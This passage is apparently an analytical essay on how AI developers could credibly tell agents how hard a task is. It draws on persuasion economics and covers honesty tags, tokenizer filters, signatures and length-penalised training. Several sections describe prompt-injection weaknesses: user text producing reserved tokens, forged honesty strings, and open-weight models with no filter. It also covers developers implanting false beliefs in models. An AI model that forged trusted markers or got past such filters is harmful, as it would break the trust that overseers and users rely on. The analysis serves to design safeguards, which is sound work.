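The calculation also makes the harsh assumption that later models would disbelieve the developer forever. If only the next generation disbelieved it and the one after believed it again, the developer would keep the 3/7 rule when 0.6δ ≥ 0.4, or δ ≥ 2/3. It would never keep a promise of full truth, because breaking it would gain 0.7 and lose at most 0.3. For that promise to hold, disbelief would have to last at least three generations, and with exactly three, δ would have to be at least about 0.88.

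Suppose every breach of a truth promise were detected. The 3/7 rule would then become harder to keep than the truth promise only if fewer than 2 in 7 of its breaches were detected. Detection could easily be that rare, because a breach of the 3/7 rule shows only in frequencies across many cases, whereas one proven lie is enough to show that a truth promise was broken.

### When a record has to tell luck from cheating

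In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) study a sender whose only source of credibility is his wish to persuade people in the future. Their example is an online seller who meets a new customer each period. Each customer sees all the seller's earlier claims and the reviews that followed. The payoffs match those of the running example, but the prior is 1/3.

A truthful seller does well here if the reviews are always accurate. Customers would stop believing him after a lie, so he doesn't lie, and they never have to punish him. A rule that mixes truth and exaggeration works much less well. In the running example, the developer must sometimes call a hopeless task "within reach" and sometimes "out of reach", and it will be willing to do both only if they are worth the same to it. Saying "within reach" brings persistence worth 1 now, so it must also bring a loss of future credibility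 worth 1, which cancels the gain. The developer therefore gains nothing from hopeless tasks and averages 0.3, the same as if it had told the truth, while the agent does worse than it would under the truth.

Best and Quigley prove that this holds generally. Except in some knife-edge cases, a patient sender gets as much from reputation as from commitment only if later receivers see the true state perfectly and the best policy assigns each state a fixed message. The 3/7 rule fails the second condition, while always telling the truth meets it but can still fail the first. If the record of whether a task was within reach is right only 90% of the time, some honest labels look like lies and get punished, and the developer's average falls from 0.3 to about 0.27. At 70% accuracy, it falls to 0.17.

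The agents may also lose trust through bad luck alone. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), receivers start by accepting the sender's rule, but bad outcomes can erode their trust. If every action reveals something about the state, the receivers almost surely accept the rule again in the long run. In the running example, stopping reveals nothing about the state, so the result doesn't assure a developer that agents who no longer trust its labels will trust them again.

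Best and Quigley offer two remedies. In the first, the seller shakes a coin in a cup and peeks at it before making his claim, and the customer sees the coin only after deciding. Everyone can then check whether the seller was entitled to exaggerate. A developer could have an outside body draw a number between 0 and 1 for each task, show it to the developer, and publish it after the run. The rule would be to call a hopeless task "within reach" only if the number was below 3/7. The agent would face the same odds as before, but calling even one hopeless task "within reach" when its number was 0.8 would now prove a breach. With a perfectly accurate record, the developer gets the full 0.6. With a record that is right 90% of the time, it gets about 0.58, more than double what it would get without the published numbers.

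For the second, a "review aggregator" rates the seller good or bad. A good rating lasts for a fixed number of sales, and the seller keeps it if he has had few enough bad reviews by the end. Otherwise the rating turns bad for a set time and customers ignore him. Customers see the rating but not the reviews behind it, and they don't know when the next test is due. The scheme depends on this ignorance, because a seller with a comfortable score near the end of a test period will exaggerate every time, and customers would stop listening if they knew he was in that position. Since they don't know, they can respond only to how he behaves on average. *Persuasion for the long run*, the version later published in the Journal of Political Economy, shows that coarse summary statistics can support even full Bayesian persuasion without costly punishment.

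Deployed agents are already rather like these customers. An agent that sees one prompt doesn't know how many hopeful labels the developer has sent this quarter, so it can respond only to the average rate. This is why the generation arithmetic could treat the 3/7 rule as something a developer either keeps or breaks. With enough tasks, the average is also easy to check. Out of 10,000 tasks, 7,000 are out of reach, and the rule gives the hopeful label to 3,000 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 41. A developer that used a rate of 1/2 would send about 3,500, which is twelve standard deviations too many. One report for each model generation might therefore bind a developer better than a live public tally, because an agent with internet access could check the tally to see when the developer had room to exaggerate.

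Some evidence from finance suggests that publishing totals changes behaviour. In 2002, a self-regulatory body in the American securities industry made brokerages disclose how often they gave each type of recommendation. Best and Quigley cite studies finding that the share of "buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42% and that prices responded more strongly to each "buy". But such totals can be a poor check on whether brokerages gave the right recommendations.

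### What an auditor can learn by counting labels

Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, analyse a receiver who sees how often the sender sends each message, but not how the sender chooses which one to send. Universities, for example, often publish how many A's they give without showing how they chose who got them. The sender announces a disclosure policy and can secretly switch to any other policy that sends each message as often as the announced one would. They call a policy credible if no such switch would benefit the sender.

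In the running example, an auditor would check that 60% of tasks carried the label "within reach". That check is enough as long as the developer values persistence equally on every task. The developer could move the label from an achievable task to a hopeless one, but it would gain nothing, because the agent would still persist on 600 tasks in 1,000. Lin and Liu prove that every policy is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. In such cases, publishing the frequencies and sticking to them achieves the same result as full commitment.

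The result changes if persistence on out-of-reach tasks is worth 2 to the developer and persistence on the others is worth 1, perhaps because the developer learns more from tasks at the edge of its model's abilities. Under the 3/7 rule, the developer gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9. If it instead labels all 300 achievable tasks "out of reach" and 600 hopeless ones "within reach," the agent abandons every task it could have done and persists on 600 it can't do, which raises the developer's payoff to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The auditor sees nothing wrong because 60% of tasks are still labeled "within reach."

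An agent that foresaw this would ignore the labels. Labeling every task truthfully wouldn't help, since the developer could swap the 300 hopeful labels onto hopeless tasks and double its payoff from 0.3 to 0.6. The developer could gain from a swap under any policy, because any label that makes the agent persist must go to some achievable tasks, and some other label must make the agent stop on hopeless ones. Lin and Liu use the same prior and threshold in their example of a used-car dealer. She always prefers to sell, but she gains less from selling a good car than a bad one because an unsold good car is still worth something to her. If buyers can see only how many cars pass inspection, she sells none.

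If persistence is instead worth 2 on achievable tasks and 1 on hopeless ones, the same swap lowers the developer's payoff from 0.9 to 0.6, so the 3/7 rule is credible. Lin and Liu's corresponding example is a school that wants to place all its students but cares more about placing good ones. They show that, with more levels of difficulty and more possible actions, the auditor's method works exactly when the developer couldn't gain by passing labels around any closed chain of tasks.

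Counting labels is therefore a reasonable check on a developer that mainly wants solved problems, but it is useless if the developer mainly wants to watch its model struggle. An agent may not know which kind of developer it is working for. An auditor can guard against the swap by also recording whether each run succeeds. If the agent always succeeds when a task is within reach, half of the runs labelled "within reach" succeed under the 3/7 rule and none do after the swap.

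*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows that repeated interaction can supply part of the commitment, even if the sender never observes what the receiver did or what she herself earned. Any equilibrium payoff of a model like Lin and Liu's, in which the sender must preserve the message frequencies, is also available in the long-run game. A sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state gets as much as a committed one. Someone still has to track how often each message is sent, and as with all reputation, this requires a receiver that lasts or one that inherits the record.

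### When the developer keeps the record

The developer's record reaches a new model mostly through data the developer has chosen. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) considers a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones and can erase his own actions from the record at a small loss to his payoff. He is either an honest type, who always does the right thing and never erases anything, or an opportunist. The opportunist gains from posing as honest once he has a long enough good record. But if he is sufficiently long-lived, his payoff over the whole game is close to the lowest that the other players could hold him to. In the running example this would be 0, which the agent can impose by always stopping.

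Forethought's promise not to filter violations out of the training data is meant to prevent this kind of erasure. It has the same weakness as the labels, though, because a model can't detect what its developer left out. Outsiders would need access to the training data, or at least the logs, to confirm that the developer kept the promise. The public internet helps somewhat, because a company that removed every mention of a scandal from its data would also remove a lot of ordinary news, and the scandal would still be in rival companies' training data. But mislabelled tasks are unlikely to become scandals, and unless an employee speaks up or a reviewer publishes the figures, there will be nothing about them on the internet to train a later model on.

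### Promises that companies revise

A company can also abandon a policy openly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was public and concerned a matter Anthropic considers central to its mission, so an agent could reasonably doubt that a rule about the wording of prompts would last longer.

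One answer is that a rule about labels is much easier to keep than a promise to pause, because a pause could lose a company its place in the market, whereas honest labels lose it some persistence. But the value of persistence can jump too, for example if a rival is close to solving the same problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, a developer that has promised full truth will keep its promise until one generation's persistence is worth about 4 times the usual amount, or 13.5 times if it has promised the 3/7 rule instead.

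An open revision also differs from a secret breach because nobody is deceived if the agents hear of it in time and stop relying on the labels. But it can mislead agents that still act on what they learned under the old policy. Suppose that at each yearly review there is a 20% chance that the company drops its rule and starts calling every task achievable, and that a deployed agent never hears about the change. After two reviews, the agent should think there is a 64% chance that the rule still applies, which is above the 57% it needs to rely on the labels. After three, the chance is 51% and the agent should ignore them. The company could avoid this by promising to follow the version of the policy each model was trained on until it retires that model. Revisions would then apply only to later models.

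Forethought warns that going back on a commitment of this kind could be very bad, because it would set a damaging precedent in the area where the company wants more trust. It strongly recommends that a real policy explain how firmly the company commits to each item and what it would take to change it, but its own draft leaves both out. A company might have good reasons to avoid strong commitments at this stage. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi argues that it is very obviously too early for Anthropic to make the constitution difficult to amend, since circumstances will change quickly and the document is at best a second draft.

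### What developers have promised their models

Anthropic also makes some promises to Claude in the constitution, which it published in January 2026 to describe the character and values it wants Claude to have. It says it will explain its reasoning, seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, and "tell Claude the things it needs to know about its situation." One could read the last promise as covering how hard a task is, but Anthropic decides what Claude needs to know.

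Anthropic's statements about honesty are more cautious. It says it cares about being honest with Claude but is still working out how to balance this against other considerations, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to run for real. A persistence test with an impossible task would probably count as one of those scenarios. Anthropic hopes "to find ways to help Claude trust us when it counts," but an agent can't use that hope to estimate how often tasks are mislabelled.

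The same document contains a much firmer promise on another subject. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the models it has deployed, for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete them. The promise specifies an action, a duration and an exception, and deleting the weights would plainly break it. A comparable promise about difficulty labels would specify how often mislabelling is allowed, which models are covered and which tests are exempt.

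In the announcement that accompanied the constitution, Anthropic said it wanted future models to be able to look back on the document as an honest and sincere attempt to help Claude understand its situation. That is close to the idea that later generations will judge the record, but to judge it they would need to know what the company did as well as what it wrote. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that the constitution gives little context on how Anthropic incorporates it into Claude's training and says very little about the company's more specific guidelines.

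Other developers may not want this kind of relationship with their models. Microsoft's "humanist AI code of conduct", published in September 2026, rejects the idea of AI welfare or legal personhood, the Harvard Gazette reports. A developer that holds this position can still publish its labelling rule, because the reputation argument depends only on what the developer loses when later models stop believing it.

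## The view that fixed prompting conventions supply commitment

A developer that has published a rule for labelling task difficulty can still depart from it in the next prompt. A convention for writing prompts could remove some of that freedom, because the developer would decide how to describe difficulty before looking at the task. How much freedom it removes depends on whether the convention fixes the prompt's wording, the set of labels, or the rule for assigning labels based on difficulty.

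### Wording, vocabulary and rules

Suppose every prompt contains the sentence "This task is within reach." Because the sentence appears on both achievable and hopeless tasks, the agent learns nothing from it about which kind it faces, and the agent in the running example stops every time. OpenAI told a model to assume that a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture exists. If it included such a line in every prompt about an open problem, a model that knew this would learn nothing from the line about any one problem, though the line might still work as an instruction. If a developer instead keeps an encouraging template and a sober one, and picks between them after looking at the task, the choice of template is itself a difficulty label, and nothing commits the developer to choosing truthfully.

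A fixed vocabulary limits the developer to writing "within reach" or "out of reach", which prevents vague wording and makes the labels easier to count. But a person still chooses the label after looking at the task, so the labels remain cheap talk, and in the running example they still can't change what the agent does.

A commitment device requires the developer to decide what it will say before it knows how hard the task is, and only a fixed rule meets this condition. The agent must also know the rule, and something must stop the developer from breaking it.

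AI companies already use some fixed conventions, but for other purposes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction an authority level, so that the model can resolve conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, businesses building on the model, and users. This could settle whose instructions the model follows about how long to work, but it doesn't guarantee that a factual claim about difficulty is true, since a source with high authority can be wrong or lie.

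### A difficulty field that software fills in

In the strongest version of this view, software measures something about the task, applies a rule and writes the resulting difficulty label into a prompt field that no person can edit.

Suppose the software looks up similar tasks that the agent attempted earlier and calculates the share it completed. Suppose also that this pass rate is a good estimate of the chance that the new task is within reach. A batch of 1,000 tasks might look like this:

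| Pass rate on similar tasks | Number of tasks | Number within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 160 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 |
| 5% | 400 | 20 |

As before, 300 tasks are within reach, and the agent persists if the odds are at least even. If the field shows the exact pass rate, the agent persists on the 200 tasks in the top row. If it shows only whether the rate is above or below 30%, the agent persists on the 400 tasks above the cutoff, because 240 of them are within reach. With a cutoff of 10%, 600 tasks are above the cutoff but only 280 are within reach, so the agent stops on all 600.

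The 30% cutoff therefore gives the developer twice as much persistence as the exact figures do and, unlike under the 3/7 rule, every label is literally true. A rule that also randomly moved two thirds of the 20% tasks above the line would bring persistence to about 533 tasks, but a reviewer can check a cutoff one task at a time.

### What the field leaves open

The developer still chooses what to measure. A task that the agent completes on 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so a field could truthfully show either number. The developer also decides which earlier tasks count as similar. An open conjecture in graph theory looks much easier if that group includes textbook exercises on the subject. None of this misleads an agent that knows the metric, as long as the developer can't switch metrics from task to task.

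Repeating the measurement has a similar effect. Suppose the pass rate comes from ten trial attempts and the true rate is 20%. The task has a 32% chance of reaching the 30% cutoff by luck. If the developer can run the set of ten attempts three times and keep the best result, the chance rises to 69%. The rule would have to allow only one measurement per task, or require the developer to report how many there were.

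The choice of tasks matters even if the software doesn't change. Suppose the developer saves money by sending 150 of the 80% tasks to a cheaper model. The agent now sees 250 tasks above the 30% cutoff, of which 120 (48%) are solvable. It should stop on all of them, but it will persist if it still assumes the old mix. The developer could also send some tasks without the field. If it did this whenever the pass rate was low, an agent that knew this would treat a missing field as a low score.

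The convention fixes only the difficulty field, not the rest of the prompt. An engineer can leave the field at 5% and write next to it that an expert has just found a promising approach. In theory the agent should ignore this addition if the developer would write it whether or not it was true, but a trained model might not. A strict convention could forbid any other mention of difficulty, but the task itself can still reveal its reputation, since a model will recognise a famous conjecture.

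### Honesty tags

An honesty tag is meant to show the agent which statements in a prompt it can rely on. Finnveden's proposal in the Redwood Research essay uses a single string, and the developer promises to be honest wherever that string is present. Forethought limits the promise to statements between an opening and a closing tag. Forethought's procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The developer reserves the tags and includes information about them in the model's first stage of training.
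2. In later training, it teaches the model what they mean and how to distinguish them from near copies, such as versions with odd spacing or different capital letters. Giving the real tags their own token might help.
3. It filters the tags out of everything that outside users and internal tools send, along with similar strings if the model might confuse them.
4. It lets only designated administrators use the tags, and makes its security team responsible for keeping everyone else out.
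5. It logs each use for later review.

Forethought leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing them would give the model more evidence that the policy is real, but users could then try to misuse them. Finnveden favours announcing the string and relying on the filter. He also suggests that users who want a model to believe them could use the string if they let the company audit their requests for lies. A business that posts tasks for an agent might find that worthwhile.

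A tag can make a statement believable, but it doesn't oblige the developer to make one. If the developer could tag a task "within reach" only when that was true, it would tag the 300 achievable tasks in 1,000. The agent would persist on those and take a missing tag as a sign that the task was out of reach. This would serve the developer as well as promising the truth about every task. But Forethought doesn't want models to treat a missing tag as significant evidence of deception, which is one reason to use tags rarely. If the developer tagged only 30 of the achievable tasks, 270 of the other 970 would still be within reach. That is 28%, compared with 30% of all tasks, so a missing tag would tell the agent little. A field that appears on every task avoids the problem, because the developer doesn't choose when to speak. The software could write that field inside the tags, but then the tags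 would no longer be rare.

### Imitation, rival strings and open weights

The most obvious objection is that users will imitate the tag. The proposers rely on the filter to prevent this, and research on prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model should treat as data) gives some idea of how well it might work. *StruQ* (2024) describes an early design that marks the parts of a prompt with reserved tokens and repeatedly removes matching strings from user data until none remain. Many deployed systems have weaker protection. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) examined 256 chat tokenizers, the programs that convert text into the numbered tokens a model reads. In all of them, ordinary text in a user's message could produce a reserved token, and the usual recommended setting left more than half of them open. They propose giving reserved tokens no text form, so that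 only the software that assembles the prompt can insert them. Users could not type an honesty tag built this way.

Finnveden accepts that some employees have enough access to get past a filter, but thinks it is still worth making this harder and limiting how many people can do it. He is less hopeful about customers who can fine-tune a model, since they can probably train away any protection it has. He says a company could, in principle, monitor them.

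Users can also invent a different string and claim that it has the same authority, which a filter for the real tag won't catch. The proposers would train models to trust only the tag they learned, and Forethought adds that the company should neither teach a model to trust a false tag nor take advantage of a model that does. Training models to trust only the real tag may be hard. When Yang and colleagues gave models a bare task instruction, text that looked like a reserved marker influenced them nearly as much as the real marker. The real marker made much more difference to some models once the instructions warned them to treat user text as data.

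*LTBD* (2026) points out that marking a boundary doesn't ensure that a model will respect it. Its method trains four special tokens to carry the boundary's meaning without changing the model's weights, so an honesty tag might be added to an existing model in a similar way. But no amount of training can guarantee that a model will respect the boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) presents a theorem that if trusted and untrusted text share one stream of tokens and the model judges them by content alone, some outside text has a non-zero chance of passing as trusted, however the model learned to separate the two.

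That chance could be small, and difficulty labels don't need perfect security. In the running example, the hopeful label still works if fewer than 3/7 of the hopeless tasks carry a forged one. But an attacker who found a string that worked could keep using it.

Open-weight models pose a harder problem because anyone can download and run them without the developer's filter. Their reserved strings are also public. Yang and colleagues exclude callers who supply token numbers directly, since no change to the tokenizer can stop them. Forethought replies that the company should make misuse more difficult, discourage it culturally and, if enforcement is weak, train its models to reflect that. This keeps a model from relying on the tag too much, but it also makes the tag less useful to an honest developer.

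### Signatures and hashes

A common suggestion is to replace the tag with a cryptographic signature. The model would know a public key and trust only messages signed with the matching private key, which a few people would hold. Finnveden knows of no scheme that a language model could check in its own forward pass, the computation by which it produces each token, so the model would have to use an outside tool. He guesses that making sure nobody has tampered with the tool is about as easy as making sure the filter works, so the signature would add little. He allows that there may be a clever way for current or future models to check a signature by themselves.

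A hash has the same problem. It is a fingerprint of a string that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. *Hashmarks* (2023) gives the example of a server that can check a password while storing only its hash. Forethought describes a variant in which the company keeps the honesty string secret and publishes its hash. This would publicly commit the company to one string without revealing it to users. But a model can't easily calculate the hash to check the string, and the company could fake the output of any tool that did it for the model.

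Signatures work well against outsiders if software checks them. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) describes a system that signs each segment of a prompt together with information about its source and type. A program verifies the signature, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A signature shows who signed a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. A developer with the key could still sign a statement that a hopeless task is "within reach".

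An independent evaluator with its own key would be more useful. It could measure the pass rate and sign the figure together with the text of the task, so the developer couldn't alter the figure or attach it to another task without invalidating the signature. The agent would still depend on whoever ran the verification. Current commercial signatures don't solve this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' output so that their own servers can recognise it when a customer sends it back, but outsiders can't use these signatures to verify where the output came from.

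### Software the agent can't inspect

The agent sees the finished field but not the program that wrote it. If an engineer lowered the cutoff this morning, the prompt would look the same, and the same developer would write any line giving the software's version number. The view's proponents have no established technical answer to this problem. Forethought acknowledges that the developer could spoof the tools a model would need, and cites some possible solutions by Alek Westover. The other safeguards it proposes are outside the prompt, such as logs, public reports, or a contract under which the developer pays a penalty for each violation.

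A developer could also leave the prompt alone and change what the model believes by fine-tuning it or using steering vectors, which alter its internal activity as it runs. Finnveden would allow a developer to implant a false belief this way only where stating the same falsehood would be allowed. Forethought is unsure, partly because a model may be unable to reason normally about an implanted belief or consider whether it came with honesty tags.

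Automation does make the rule easier for an outsider to monitor. A reviewer can check the program's version history, its inputs and the mix of tasks, instead of considering a separate human choice in every prompt, as handwritten labels require. But one undetected change can affect every later label. If the developer in the example secretly moved the cutoff from 30% to 10%, an agent that still trusted the old rule would persist on 600 tasks instead of 400, and its total payoff would fall from 80 to −40.

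## The view that commitment is unnecessary

Training, published policies and fixed conventions all still require the agent to take something on trust. A developer could try to do without that trust by proving how hard a task is, ordering the agent to keep working, changing the agent's reward, or letting the agent judge the task for itself.

### Proof in place of promises

An agent doesn't have to trust a statement it can check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number, because the buyer can count the apples later, but he may say less than he knows. If he says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer should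 assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to reveal the true number. Economists call this unravelling.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can hide any of his data about a product but can't falsify it. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters. A developer that could prove its pass rates would be in the same position. The agent would take "at least 30%" to mean 30%, and a missing figure to mean that all earlier attempts had failed.

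In the running example, the developer would show its proof on the 300 out of 1,000 tasks that are achievable, and the agent would persist on those and stop on the rest. The developer would get 0.3 without promising anything, the same as if it had committed to telling the truth.

Finer evidence can bring the developer the full 0.6. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies a sender who knows the state and can make any true statement about it, however vague, but no false one. This sender can match the commitment payoff exactly when some optimal policy involves no randomness and never leaves the sender worse off than full disclosure would. If the developer can prove where a task ranks in difficulty among the 1,000, it can prove "this is one of the easiest 600" about 600 tasks. Half of those are within reach, so the agent persists on all 600. The developer can't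 prove the same statement about the 601st task, and the agent treats any weaker statement as bad news.

If the developer can prove only whether a task is within reach, it can't get more than 0.3. It can't use the 3/7 rule, which treats some hopeless tasks differently from others, because it would have no true statement that applies only to the chosen ones. Titova and Zhang find that verifiability and commitment are interchangeable when the receiver has two actions and the state can vary finely enough.

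### Evidence that the developer might be hiding

Unravelling depends on the agent knowing what evidence the developer has. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggests that later work could make the amount of data random and impossible to verify.

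Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Dye considers a sender who may have no evidence, so a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none. The 2019 paper finds a common theme in this research: unravelling fails when the receiver doesn't know how much evidence exists and the sender can't prove that it has no more.

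Suppose an agent works 10 hours on a task it knows is achievable, none on a task it knows is hopeless, and otherwise in proportion to the probability that the task is achievable. Of 1,000 tasks, 300 are achievable and 700 are hopeless. The developer has conclusive evidence about half of each group, and stays silent when the evidence shows that a task is hopeless. It is therefore silent about all 700 hopeless tasks and the 150 achievable ones for which it has no evidence. When the developer is silent, the agent puts the probability that the task is achievable at 150/850, or about 0.18, and works 1.8 hours. The developer gets 1.8 hours of work on each task it can prove is hopeless. But the agent also works only 1.8 hours on each task about which nobody has evidence, and it would have worked 3 hours if it had known that nobody did.

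An agent that can only persist or stop reacts more strongly to silence. In the running example it would stop, so it would persist on the 150 achievable tasks with proof and abandon the 150 achievable tasks without it.

There is often no conclusive evidence of an AI task's difficulty. A third party may hold a solution to a competition problem and could vouch for it without showing it to the agent. But an open conjecture has no known solution, and failed attempts don't prove that it is too hard to solve. Logs of those attempts are weaker evidence, and somebody other than the developer would have to vouch for them, because a developer can write a false log nearly as easily as a false difficulty label. Even authentic logs are weak evidence without a count of all the attempts.

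Grossman's seller can also offer a warranty, which gives him a reason to be truthful that a developer lacks. A buyer can return a diamond that weighs less than the seller said, but an agent can't recover the effort it spent on a long, fruitless run. A developer could credit that effort to the agent's budget for other tasks, but the agent would have to trust the developer to do so.

### Showing one result out of many

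An agent that knows the developer is selective can allow for it. In Arieli and Stewart's model, all testing is private, and the sender chooses its tests without knowing the state. If the sender wants the same thing in every state, it repeats one test as often as it can and discloses only the best result.

In the running example, suppose the test is a short trial run that achievable tasks always pass and hopeless ones sometimes pass. For the developer to get 0.6, 3/7 of the hopeless tasks must pass at least once. The more trials the agent thinks the developer has run, the less likely a hopeless task must be to pass a single trial.

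| Trials the developer can run | Hopeless tasks that pass any one trial | Chance that the task is within reach if the trial shown were the only one | Agent's actual posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 3, equally likely | 26% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.89 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the agent doesn't know whether the developer ran one trial or three. It discounts the result to account for both possibilities, and the discount is right on average. The developer can't gain by showing a different test or saying nothing, because the agent would stop. The developer therefore doesn't need to promise which tests it will run or which results it will show.

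For the promise to be unnecessary, the developer must be unable to fabricate a result, and the agent must know both how often hopeless tasks pass the test and how likely each number of trials is. In the model, chance sets the number of trials, but a real developer can buy more computation to run more trials. If the agent expects one or three trials and the developer runs ten, about 95% of hopeless tasks will produce a result worth showing.

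Arieli and Stewart also consider a sender who sometimes can't run any test. In the running example, even a small chance of this prevents the developer from getting the full 0.6. The developer has nothing to show on those tasks, and the agent has to stop whenever it is shown nothing, because otherwise the developer would hide every bad result. But the loss is gradual, and a developer with no trial for 10% of tasks can still get 0.54.

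Dai and colleagues object that a sender might hide the results of further private tests. This objection doesn't apply to the running example, where the agent already persists after a passed trial and knows after a failed one that the task is hopeless, so further results can't help the developer. It does apply to the earlier example with long runs, short runs and stopping. There the developer's best policy sometimes leaves the agent assigning probability 1/4 to the task being within reach, which is just enough for a short run. The developer would then like to run a conclusive test in private and show the result only if it was good, since a good result would turn the short run into a long one. If the agent is unsure enough about how many private tests the developer can run, its suspicion keeps the developer's payoff below the commitment payoff of 1.5.

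By contrast, the developer can still get 1.5 in this example under the weaker definition of equilibrium in Arieli and Stewart's main result. That definition lets the agent ignore a conclusive proof it didn't expect to see. An agent that sees a valid proof will presumably believe it, so the less favourable result seems the better guide.

Dai and colleagues also find that the problem disappears if the receiver knows the maximum number of extra tests. The sender can then run that many uninformative tests and disclose them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. A developer could do the same if it had a fixed computing quota for trials, metered by someone the agent can rely on. Verifying the quota would be much easier than verifying that every label is true.

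### Ordering effort instead of describing difficulty

A developer that wants more effort can also ask for it directly. In July 2026 OpenAI published the prompt behind its model's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which is roughly that a set of loops can cover every edge of a suitable network exactly twice. Much of the prompt is about effort, but OpenAI never claims in it that the problem is easy or that the model can solve it.

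| Kind of statement | Example | Can it be false? | What makes the agent act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulation | "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists" | No | Willingness to reason from a premise |
| Order | Spend at least 8 hours before giving up; don't answer that the problem is open | No | Willingness to follow instructions |
| Assertion | "This conjecture is within your reach" (not in the prompt) | Yes | Belief in the developer |

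An assertion needs to be credible but a stipulation doesn't, so the prompt seems to avoid the problem of commitment entirely. However, the line between the two isn't perfectly sharp. OpenAI also told the model not to search for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", and a model might infer from "benchmark" that somebody already has the answer. A stipulation, like any template, can also become a hint if a developer uses it selectively.

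The theory of persuasion implies a limit on orders. A label can be a recommended action, so an agent that followed "keep working" only when it expected to gain would ignore the order if it came with every task. The order works if training has made the agent value compliance for its own sake. In the running example, the agent loses 0.4 on average by persisting without a label, so an order gets it to persist on every task if it would lose more than that by disobeying. On a task with a 1% chance of success, it would have to lose at least 0.98 by disobeying.

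An order can also reveal difficulty. If a developer asked for eight hours on open conjectures and ten minutes on exercises, an agent that knew this would learn how hard a problem was from the time requested. Ordering the same amount of time for every problem avoids this, but it prevents the developer from using what it knows about where effort is most useful.

The run provides little evidence of how well these lines work. The model returned in under an hour instead of eight, although The Decoder reports that 64 subagents worked in parallel, and together they could have done many more than eight hours of work. It returned with a proof, which was the point of the order, so the run did not test whether the order would have kept a failing model working for eight hours.

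Neither OpenAI's document nor The Decoder's account includes a comparison run without these lines. Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt is scaffolding to make the model put in the effort, but the scaffolding has many parts. OpenAI also asked for diverse approaches, kept most agents unaware of which approach was currently favoured, and had adversarial agents check each candidate proof. Any of these could have mattered more than the stipulation or the eight hours.

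Success stories are also a selected sample. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, thinks AI may have found this proof because it doesn't get discouraged when the natural approach fails and keeps trying small variations. But he also says AI companies are working on many open problems at once and reporting only the successes. Without the failures, we can't tell how often such a prompt works, or how often a model that has to assume a proof exists produces a false one.

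The prompt also gives conflicting instructions about failure. One is to report the strongest rigorous result and the remaining gap if no complete proof survives. A later one is to return only with a complete proof, and it forbids partial results and explanations of why the problem is hard. A model that strictly followed the later instruction would have no permitted way to stop on an impossible problem.

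### Changing what the agent wants

The conflict in the running example comes from the agent's payoffs, and a developer that trains the agent can change them. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and a failed run is worth −c. The agent persists if its probability of success is at least c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the threshold is 1/2, as before. If the developer lowers c to 3/7, the threshold falls to 0.3, and the agent persists on every task even if the developer tells it nothing. For the agent to persist on a task with a 1% chance of success, c can be at most about 0.01.

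A developer that pays for the computation wouldn't want c to be zero. It could instead give the agent the developer's own valuation. If a solution is worth a hundred times as much to the developer as a run costs, both should want to attempt any task with at least a 1% chance of success. No conflict would remain, and the agent could believe the developer's labels because the developer would have no reason to distort them. Labels would still help an agent divide one budget among many tasks.

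In practice, training often penalizes length by an amount unrelated to the value of the solution. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics with a deliberately simple reward of this kind, which gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted the length of the reasoning as a fraction of the maximum. Under this reward, a model with no answer yet loses 0.5 if it uses another half of the maximum length. It gains on average only if the extra reasoning brings at least a 50% chance of success, which is the threshold in the running example.

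The training method can make this worse. It scores each of several attempts at the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. When a model can't yet solve a problem and every attempt fails, the attempts differ only in length, so the shortest failure gets the best score. A length penalty a tenth as large would produce the same scores, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

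When He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the length penalty, its reasoning at first became shorter without losing accuracy. But the average length later rose again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. The researchers conjecture that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution.

Models trained with a bonus for length wrote more, but the later increases tended to come with more repetition. Longer reasoning also made little difference on the hardest problems, which a model solved at most a quarter of the time. Length mattered mainly on problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, where accuracy fell as answers became shorter or longer than a correct answer usually was. These results come from short mathematics problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to a large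 model that works for hours on a conjecture.

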